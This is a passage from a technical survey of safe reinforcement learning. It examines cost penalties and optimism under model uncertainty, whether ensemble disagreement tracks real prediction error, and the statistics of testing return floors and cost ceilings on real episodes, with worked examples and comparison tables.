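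The starting value of κ also matters. When too few candidate plans fit the budget, CAP's planner for continuous tasks prefers those with the lowest corrected cost. If κ starts between 0.75 and 1, no policy in the chain fits the budget, but the one with the lowest corrected cost always leaves the site. Its real cost is under budget, so κ falls to a workable value. If κ starts above 1, the policy with the lowest corrected cost never leaves. Its real cost is over budget, so the rule raises κ further. The robot then collects no data about leaving, so the uncertainty that keeps it at the site never shrinks.

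Ma, Bastani and colleagues choose the starting value of κ by search. They first tested CAP on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds, with 30 rounds of 500 real steps in each. CAP came close to the best possible return, and none of its policies exceeded the cost budget. Training with no penalty reached the optimum but produced the most violations, and three fixed values of κ gave more violations and lower returns than CAP. The theorem doesn't explain why CAP had no violations, because it covers a fixed penalty large enough to bound the error, whereas CAP lowers its penalty whenever cost is under budget.

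They also tested a simulated running robot with a speed limit and a racing game in which the car must never skid. CAP trained for 100,000 steps on the robot and 200,000 on the racing game, while the model-free methods in the table trained for a million steps on each. Every episode has 1,000 steps.

| Method | Running robot: return; cost (limit 152); episodes over the limit | Racing: return; cost (limit 0); episodes over the limit |
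|---|---|---|
| CAP | 1,456; 144; 1.7 | 21.7; 0.4; 93.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,437; 151; 108 | −3.2; 0.0; 101.3 |
| FOCOPS | 1,591; 160; 203 | 23.4; 0.8; 581 |

On the running robot, CAP exceeded the limit in about 2% of its episodes and FOCOPS in 20%. In the racing game the rates were 47% and 58%, so CAP had far fewer violations in total there mainly because it needed fewer episodes. Fixed penalties again did worse. Values of 0 and 0.1 led to many violations in both tasks, and a value of 10 largely prevented the policy from learning the task.

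A simpler remedy is to tighten the budget. The developer leaves the hazard cost uncorrected and lowers d by a margin that covers the correction for every policy. In the chain, the largest correction is 0.2, for the robot that always leaves, so the model's cost has to stay below 1.7. The robot then leaves 70.6% of the time, with a guaranteed return of 1.581. That is well below 1.727, but the margin is the same for every policy, so it doesn't discourage leaving in particular. A tightened budget is therefore safer when the cautious action is also the least familiar one.

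### Why exploration needs a ceiling on return

An agent that is still collecting data has a reason to use a ceiling on return instead of a floor. Suppose one route is known to return 5, and another is expected to return 4 but could return anything from 2 to 6. An agent that compares floors never tries the second route, while one that compares ceilings tries it and either finds something better or learns that its ceiling was too high. The agent can't safely test optimistic estimates of cost in the same way, because it would discover an error by doing damage.

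*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, an early deep-learning system based on this asymmetry. LAMBDA keeps an approximate probability distribution over the parameters of one world model. It draws five versions of the model from this distribution, simulates the policy in each, and uses the highest predicted return and the highest predicted cost, which may come from different versions.

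The highest of five predicted costs is a weak upper bound on the real cost. If the real dynamics were a sixth draw from the same distribution, the real cost would exceed all five predictions one time in six. LAMBDA was nevertheless the only method to satisfy the constraint in all six simulated tasks, which used camera images as input. It used 1 or 2 million steps, while the model-free methods had 10 million or more. It failed to learn one of the tasks, pushing a box to a goal. As and colleagues found that LAMBDA's policies were safer and better at the tasks than policies trained by averaging over the five versions.

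*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism and Reward Optimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the theory for small problems with a fixed number of steps. Its algorithm, DOPE+, raises the estimated cost of each action twice, once for uncertainty about the cost itself and once for uncertainty about the transitions, and also raises the estimated reward. If the agent starts with a known safe policy, then with high probability every policy it runs stays within budget.

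Yu and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total return lost during learning compared with the best safe policy. Optimism limits regret because the agent tries policies whose return it overestimates, and each trial reduces the overestimate. The bound on regret is inversely proportional to the gap between the budget and the safe baseline policy's cost, so halving that gap doubles the bound. The bound also grows with episode length H as H^2.5, compared with H³ for the earlier algorithm DOPE. This improvement comes entirely from a smaller correction for transitions. Yu and colleagues stress that too large a correction keeps the agent from earning high rewards.

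Even their correction is very large at first. With 10 states and 100 steps, one of its terms stays above 1, the largest possible cost of a step, until the agent has tried the action more than ten billion times. The theory describes how performance scales but can't be used to find a practical value of κ.

With a bonus for reward and a penalty for cost, the uncertainty term in the combined signal is (β − λκ)w. This term favors uncertain actions when λ is below β/κ and penalizes them when λ is above it. In the chain, the switch happens at λ = 1. The return estimates that guided exploration are upper bounds, so before deployment the developer has to change the sign of β back and evaluate the final policy again.

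### SOOPER's penalty in place of a search

SOOPER is the fullest recent use of this design. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* for robots that learn in the real world. Its uncertainty set contains every dynamics function within a multiple of the model's error bars. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) searches a set of this kind for the highest cost by giving an imagined adversary an extra control that picks the next state within the error bars. Wendl and colleagues can skip this search because they prove that adding a large enough penalty to the hazard cost under the central model gives an upper bound on that highest cost.

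SOOPER starts with a cautious policy that is already safe. Before each real action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over for the rest of the episode. The main policy trains in the model, where a takeover ends the episode and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the cautious policy's return. This training has no cost constraint or multiplier, and it adds a reward bonus for uncertainty.

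In the chain, a slightly excessive penalty can trigger an unnecessary takeover. Suppose the cautious policy always leaves. Its corrected cost is 1.8, and its exact worst-case cost is 1.778. If the robot stays at the site for one step first, the corrected total is 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.9, which reaches the budget and triggers a takeover. The exact total is 1.889, which would have allowed the extra step. If the true value of u is 0.5, that step would have raised the return from 1.6 to 1.8.

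The safety theorem assumes Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics, rewards and costs with known limits on how fast they change, and a known limit on the complexity of the dynamics. It also assumes that the error bars contain the real dynamics and that the cautious policy is safe under every model in the initial set. The required penalty scale is

max(C, K) · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · b/σ,

where C is the largest cost of a step, K comes from the complexity assumption, n is the number of state dimensions, b is the multiple of the error bars and σ is the size of the noise. The noise is in the denominator because small noise makes even slightly different predictions easy to tell apart. With C = K = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, b = 2 and σ = 0.1, the scale is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds 5.9 to the cost of a step that can really cost at most 1.

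In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues measured uncertainty by disagreement among an ensemble of neural networks. They trained cautious policies under altered dynamics for five simulated tasks, then continued training under the true dynamics with five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks, and its final performance matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within budget. It also remained safe on a pole-balancing task with camera images as input and when it started from a policy trained only on 2 million recorded steps.

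They then trained a real remote-controlled race car, making 60 decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and met the safety constraint throughout. This is unusually direct evidence that a cost penalty can keep a real system safe while it learns, but the experiment doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because SOOPER also had a safe policy to fall back on.

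### When the data contain no accidents

An agent that learns offline, from recorded data alone, doesn't get the feedback that CAP and SOOPER rely on. The data may also contain few or no accidents, leaving little or nothing from which to learn the hazard cost. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PROCO, which builds caution into the cost function itself.

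PROCO gives a language model a written description of the safety rule and asks it to write a cost function stricter than the rule, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe. If the developer has any unsafe examples (at most 100), the function has to flag all of them. The share of safe data it flags also has to fall within a chosen range. If the function fails either check, PROCO sends the results back to the language model and asks for a new version.

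A learned ensemble then simulates what happens after each recorded state, to find states that are safe now but lead unavoidably to a violation. At each simulated step, PROCO uses the worst prediction in the ensemble. Its first theorem assumes that the real next state is always among the ensemble's predictions, which Xue and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true. A second theorem allows for model error by adding a term that grows with the number of steps between a state and the violation it leads to. The strict cost function reduces that number. If it flags a collision course five steps ahead instead of ten, the model has fewer steps in which to make errors.

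(The printed error term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence per step where the argument needs total variation. A divergence of 0.02 can correspond to a total variation of 0.1, so the printed term can be several times too small.)

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to several offline algorithms on simulated safety tasks and reported safety improvements of over 400%. The stricter cost protects against violations slightly beyond what the model predicts, but only if the written rule covers the hazard.

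### Does disagreement track the real error?

Each of these guarantees requires w to be at least as large as the model's real error wherever the policy goes. When the states fit in a small table, a developer can compute such a w from the number of observations. With neural networks, developers usually substitute ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several separately trained models. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared several error estimates on a simulated hopping robot and found that the ensemble's variance followed the true error most closely.

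Disagreement among predictors can rank a model's errors well and still be much smaller than the errors themselves. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released world model of a four-legged robot. The model's developers use disagreement among five predictors as a reward penalty. Over 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the errors, but it needed to be 6.6 times larger to match them after one step and 31 times larger after 100. Error bars that should have covered 68% of the errors at 100 steps covered 4.6%.

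Singh traces part of the shortfall to the design. The five predictors share most of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and each receives the group's average prediction as its next input, which keeps their predictions close together. Training the predictors separately helped but left the disagreement too small even after one step. Singh did not train a policy, so the effect of these errors in practice is unknown.

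In the chain, if w were too small by a factor of 6.6, the correction would fall from 0.059 to 0.009. The quarter-leaving policy would then have a cost ceiling of 1.891 and pass the budget of 1.9, although its real cost can be 1.939. Its return floor would be 1.873, although its real return can be 1.829. Both bounds would fail because they use the same w.

A developer can measure a constant factor and absorb it into β and κ. *UNIQ* (2026) takes a related approach to uncertainty in value estimates. The scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task, so *UNIQ* normalises it by conformal calibration, which uses errors on held-out data to set the width of error bars. But a constant cannot correct a wrong ranking, and the ranking can be wrong on unfamiliar data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a rank correlation between disagreement and future error of 0.678 on data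 like those a task policy produces, but only 0.027 on data from random behaviour.

Optimisation makes errors in the uncertainty estimate w more harmful. Training with the penalty favours policies that visit places where w is small, including places where it is small by mistake, and a larger λ strengthens this effect. The penalty discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the dynamics model, but not from exploiting errors in w.

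Disagreement can also fall when a change in the environment makes predictions worse. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three predictors on a task where a robot pushes a block, then made the floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A change in lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. All three predictors made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so their predictions didn't adjust to the new friction and stayed close together. Khan and Šiljak therefore don't expect a more diverse ensemble to help.

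The slippery floor did roughly double one measurement, the difference between the predicted camera frame and the actual one. A robot can compute this difference only after taking the step, so it could use it to switch to a cautious policy, but not to set w before the first real run.

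## Checking the bounds against real data

Every design so far relies on an assumption the training data can't confirm: that U contains p*, that a classifier has learned the right ratio, or that the penalty w is at least as large as the model's error. We can test the two bounds from any design directly on real episodes. Each bound needs its own test, because a model can predict return accurately and still get cost wrong.

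### One test for each bound

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy. Picking a policy by its test results spoils the test. If 20 policies are all over budget and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one passes 64% of the time.
2. Write down the floor on return and the ceiling on cost before the first test episode.
3. Run fresh episodes and record the discounted return and the discounted cost of each one.
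4. Compute a confidence interval for each mean. The ceiling has failed if the whole cost interval lies above it and has held if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the test needs more episodes. For the floor, the directions are reversed.

To judge the method behind the bounds, a developer has to repeat this whole process many times and count each bound's failures separately. Suppose both bounds are set at 95% confidence, and in 100 repetitions the floor never fails and the ceiling fails ten times. The pooled failure rate is 10 in 200, or the allowed 5%, even though the ceiling fails twice as often as it should. A valid ceiling would fail at least ten times in 100 repetitions with a probability of only about 3%. Each repetition needs its own training data, because policies trained on the same dataset share an uncertainty set and their ceilings may all fail together.

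The test also has to measure the quantity the bound applies to. Bossens measured undiscounted cost and scaled up the budget to match. For 200 steps at γ = 0.99, this turns a budget of 3 into 6.93. The conversion is exact only if cost is spread evenly over time. A policy that hits a hazard on each of its first six steps and never again would pass, although its discounted cost is 5.85, well over the original budget of 3.

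### How many episodes a ceiling needs

Suppose the cost of an episode always lies within a range of width B, and n independent episodes have a mean cost of ĉ. By Hoeffding's inequality, with confidence 1 − δ,

J_c ≤ ĉ + B · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

In the site–depot chain, an episode's cost ranges from 1.333, when the robot spends every other step at the site, to 2, so B is 0.667. If the true value of u is 0.25, the policy that leaves a quarter of the time has a cost of 1.829, which is 0.071 under the budget of 1.9. At 95% confidence, the added term shrinks to 0.071 after 131 episodes. The policy then passes only if its measured cost is no higher than its true cost, which happens about half the time. With 522 episodes, it passes at least 95% of the time.

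A policy whose true cost equals the budget can't reliably pass this test, no matter how many episodes are run. Constrained training tends to produce such policies, so a developer who plans to run the test should train with a slightly lower budget.

### Why rare hazards need more episodes

Suppose returns run from 0 to 100 and the claimed floor is 5 below the true return. Confirming the floor with Hoeffding's inequality then takes 600 episodes. Now suppose the only hazard is a crash, which has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. If the true crash probability is 0.001 and the claimed ceiling is 0.002, confirming the ceiling the same way takes 1.5 million episodes, ignoring discounting.

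Much of that is due to the inequality, which uses only the range. An exact binomial calculation needs just 1,497 episodes if none contains a crash, but this policy completes that many without a crash only 22% of the time. For the policy to pass about 95% of the time, the calculation needs roughly 16,000 episodes.

The rest comes from the rarity of the event. For a rare event with probability p, the standard deviation across episodes is about 1/√p times the mean, so the number of episodes needed for a given relative error grows as 1/p. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the mean takes 25 episodes for a return whose standard deviation is half its mean, and 100,000 for a crash with probability 0.001.

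A t-test can badly underestimate the upper bound on cost when failures are rare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) computes its upper bound with Student's t-test, and warns that the result is exact only under a normal distribution. If 100 episodes contain no crash, their standard deviation is zero and the t-test gives an upper bound of zero. At a true crash rate of 1%, this happens 37% of the time.

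Counting the episodes that go over budget is easier than bounding the mean cost, but it only bounds the chance of going over. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) counts them in 100 evaluation episodes and points out that bounding the mean cost needs more episodes. If none of the 100 goes over budget, the chance of going over is at most 3% at 95% confidence. With a budget of 10 and episodes that can cost up to 1,000, the mean cost could still be 39.

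### When the policy cannot run

Sometimes nobody may run the new policy before approving it, and the only real data come from an older policy π₀. A developer can then reweight the recorded episodes. Each gets a weight equal to the product, over its steps, of

π(a|s)/π₀(a|s),

and the weighted averages of return and cost are unbiased estimates for the new policy. The transition probabilities cancel, so this check doesn't depend on the learned model at all.

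The drawback is that the weights can vary enormously. If the new policy takes an action with probability 0.9 where the old one took it with probability 0.5, the ratio is 1.8, and over 20 such steps the weight reaches about 127,000. The usual remedy is to clip large weights, which lowers the estimate of any quantity that is never negative. This is harmless for a lower bound on return, which remains valid if it is too low, but dangerous for an upper bound on cost, because clipping can push the bound below the true cost.

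Suppose the old policy entered a narrow corridor in 1% of one-step episodes and the new one enters in 50%. A fifth of entries end in a crash with a cost of 1, so the new policy's expected cost is 0.1. Each recorded entry should have a weight of 50. Clipping the weights at 10 lowers the estimated cost to 0.02, and more data won't correct this. If the developer estimates the safety return, with c_max = 1, clipping lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0.58, which gives a loose but valid cost ceiling of 0.42.

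Actions that the old policy never took have the same effect as clipping, because their costs are missing from the records. The method also assumes that the records include the old policy's action probabilities and everything that influenced its choices, and that the environment hasn't changed since. None of this is easy to verify from the records.

*Hi-CoLA* (2026) trains a new controller for flexible bus routes to maximise a high-confidence lower bound on performance, learned from logged data, and compares the result with a baseline to decide whether to deploy the controller. Because the controller is trained to maximise the bound, the bound needs to be checked on data not used in training. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) keeps a second set of records for this check. If the policy fails, the method strengthens its regularisation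 and tries again, but every retry on the same records gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck. Both methods bound performance from below, so neither certificate covers a separate hazard cost.

### Warning signs of a cost bound in the wrong direction

The easiest way to find some faults before a full test is to hold the policy fixed and make the model more pessimistic about return. If the reported cost falls, it can't serve as an upper bound. In the chain, reducing u from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers both the reported return and the reported cost of the quarter-leaving policy. With the hazard at the depot, the same change raises the reported cost.

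A multiplier λ that falls to zero while real violations continue is another sign. Mankowitz and colleagues saw this on a walking robot with uncertain thigh length. Two variants didn't use a worst case for cost, though one was pessimistic about return. In both, λ quickly fell to zero because the policy met its cost limit in the unperturbed simulator, and both did poorly on the constraint in held-out simulators. λ should also be zero when the budget doesn't bind, so the developer has to check it alongside measured cost.

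The verdict may also change with the multiplier's starting value, as it did in the chain when λ started at 1.1 instead of 0.9. Multiplier methods are sensitive to initial settings for other reasons too, so the developer should freeze the policy and evaluate it at both values of λ. The policy's real cost can't depend on λ, so if the reported cost differs between the two evaluations, the learned model is changing with λ.

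### CAL and small errors near the budget

The multiplier λ can move in the wrong direction even without a learned dynamics model. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn from stored transitions, many of them collected by earlier policies. A reward estimate can be far off and still useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but the update to λ compares the cost estimate with a fixed budget. If the budget is 10, the true cost 10.5 and the estimate 9.8, an error of 7% makes λ fall when it should rise.

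Such errors tend to be underestimates because the policy is trained to choose actions with low estimated cost. Suppose two actions each cost 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The lower of the two estimates averages 4.5. Later updates use these low estimates as targets, so the bias can accumulate. Wu and colleagues compared the critic of a standard multiplier method with averages over 100 real episodes and found that the critic severely underestimated cost and the method satisfied constraints poorly.

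Their method, CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), trains several cost critics and uses

Ĉ = mean of the critics + k · standard deviation of the critics.

The cost estimates 8, 9, 10 and 11 have a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. At k = 0.5, the setting for most tasks, Ĉ is 10.06, so λ rises, whereas the mean alone would have lowered it. Ĉ is an upper confidence estimate, not a valid bound, because the critics train on the same data and can share an error.

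CAL also adds a quadratic term to the objective. While λ is greater than ρ(d − Ĉ), the policy maximises

J_r − λ(Ĉ − d) − (ρ/2)(Ĉ − d)²,

and otherwise it maximises return alone. The effective weight on cost is λ + ρ(Ĉ − d), or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, ρ = 10 and a budget of 10, the weight is 3 at an estimated cost of 10.1, 1 at 9.9 and 0 at 9.8. Like the augmented multiplier of Bossens and Nitanda, this penalty responds to the latest cost at once, which reduces oscillation around the budget.

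Wu and colleagues tested CAL on five navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks with speed limits, using six random seeds. It clearly beat three other methods that reuse old data. It also matched the reward and constraint satisfaction of the best methods that need fresh data, using at most 500,000 samples where they used 5 million. With k = 0, violations rose sharply, and the policy never settled within budget on two of the three tasks in that comparison. But even Ĉ was not an overestimate early in training on one navigation task with sparse costs.

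CAL was also tested on a real advertising platform where the policy could change only once a week. By the fourth week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the best competing method and had the lowest rate of missed targets for advertisers' return on investment, though that rate was still 17%.

Later work gives stronger support for the finding that cost critics underestimate cost than for CAL's correction. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, checked the cost critics of two other well-known methods against averages over 1,000 episodes and again found consistent underestimates. Their correction stores unsafe states in a memory and adds cost to states that resemble them, and they report far fewer violations with similar returns. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same mean-plus-deviation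 estimate as CAL for training on recorded data alone.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* introduces COX-Q, whose critics estimate the whole distribution of cost. On navigation tasks, the bias of its cost estimates shrank towards zero during training, while the estimates of CAL and the other baselines were too conservative or unstable. The paper also reports driving experiments with 2,000 test episodes per scenario. One baseline was a variant of ORAC, a method from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that keeps CAL's quadratic term and explores more boldly.

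| Method | Overtaking: collisions; timeouts | Intersection: collisions; timeouts | T-junction: collisions; timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 186; 1 | 23; 1 | 36; 17 |
| ORAC variant | 97; 887 | 18; 12 | 28; 86 |
| COX-Q | 99; 0 | 12; 0 | 21; 5 |

COX-Q had about half as many collisions as CAL, but each method was trained only once, and CAL ran with one update per sample instead of its usual 10 to 40. The cost limit was 0.01 and each collision added 10 to the cost, so the limit allowed about one collision per 1,000 episodes. Showing at 95% confidence that a method meets this limit would take 2,995 episodes without a collision.

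### Why penalised return hides the failure

In the overtaking scenario, the ORAC variant and COX-Q collide equally often, but one of them fails to finish 44% of its episodes. Reporting collisions and unfinished episodes separately makes this difference obvious. Many robust-RL experiments, including those with adversarial models, instead combine return and constraint violation in one score, the penalised return.

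Bossens reported a penalised return of −200 for a safe policy that never reached the goal, but a policy with a return of −50 that exceeded the cost limit by 0.3 could have had the same score. The score can also improve while the overshoot stays the same. In the tests by Mankowitz and colleagues, adding pessimism about return alone to DMPO raised the penalised return from 411 to 500, and the average overshoot stayed at 0.19.

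Bossens and Nitanda report return in its own column, so readers can spot violations that can't be seen from the penalised return alone. On the cart-and-pole task after the longer training period, their non-robust method with a clipped multiplier had an average return of 42.5 and a penalised return of 36.1. A Monte Carlo method scored 29.7 on both, so it essentially never exceeded the cost limit. The first method has the higher penalised return, even though it exceeded the limit by more than 1 in at least one test environment. They also report a signed version of the penalised return that rewards staying below the limit, arguing that slack makes a violation in an untested environment less likely. Slack in one environment can then cancel a violation in another, and the two methods score almost the same, 96.5 and 97.4.

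*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows a benchmark protocol that reports reward and cost separately and divides cost by the budget, so any value above 1 is a violation. This is a good way to judge a policy, but to judge the bounds, a developer should report measured return minus its lower bound and the upper bound on cost minus measured cost, each with a confidence interval. Both differences should be positive.

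Suppose a developer takes both bounds for the quarter-leaving policy from the model with u = 0.25, but the true value of u is 0.75. The claimed floor on return and ceiling on cost are both 1.829, and with enough episodes the measured return and cost both come out at 1.939. The return margin is +0.11 and the cost margin is −0.11, so they sum to zero.
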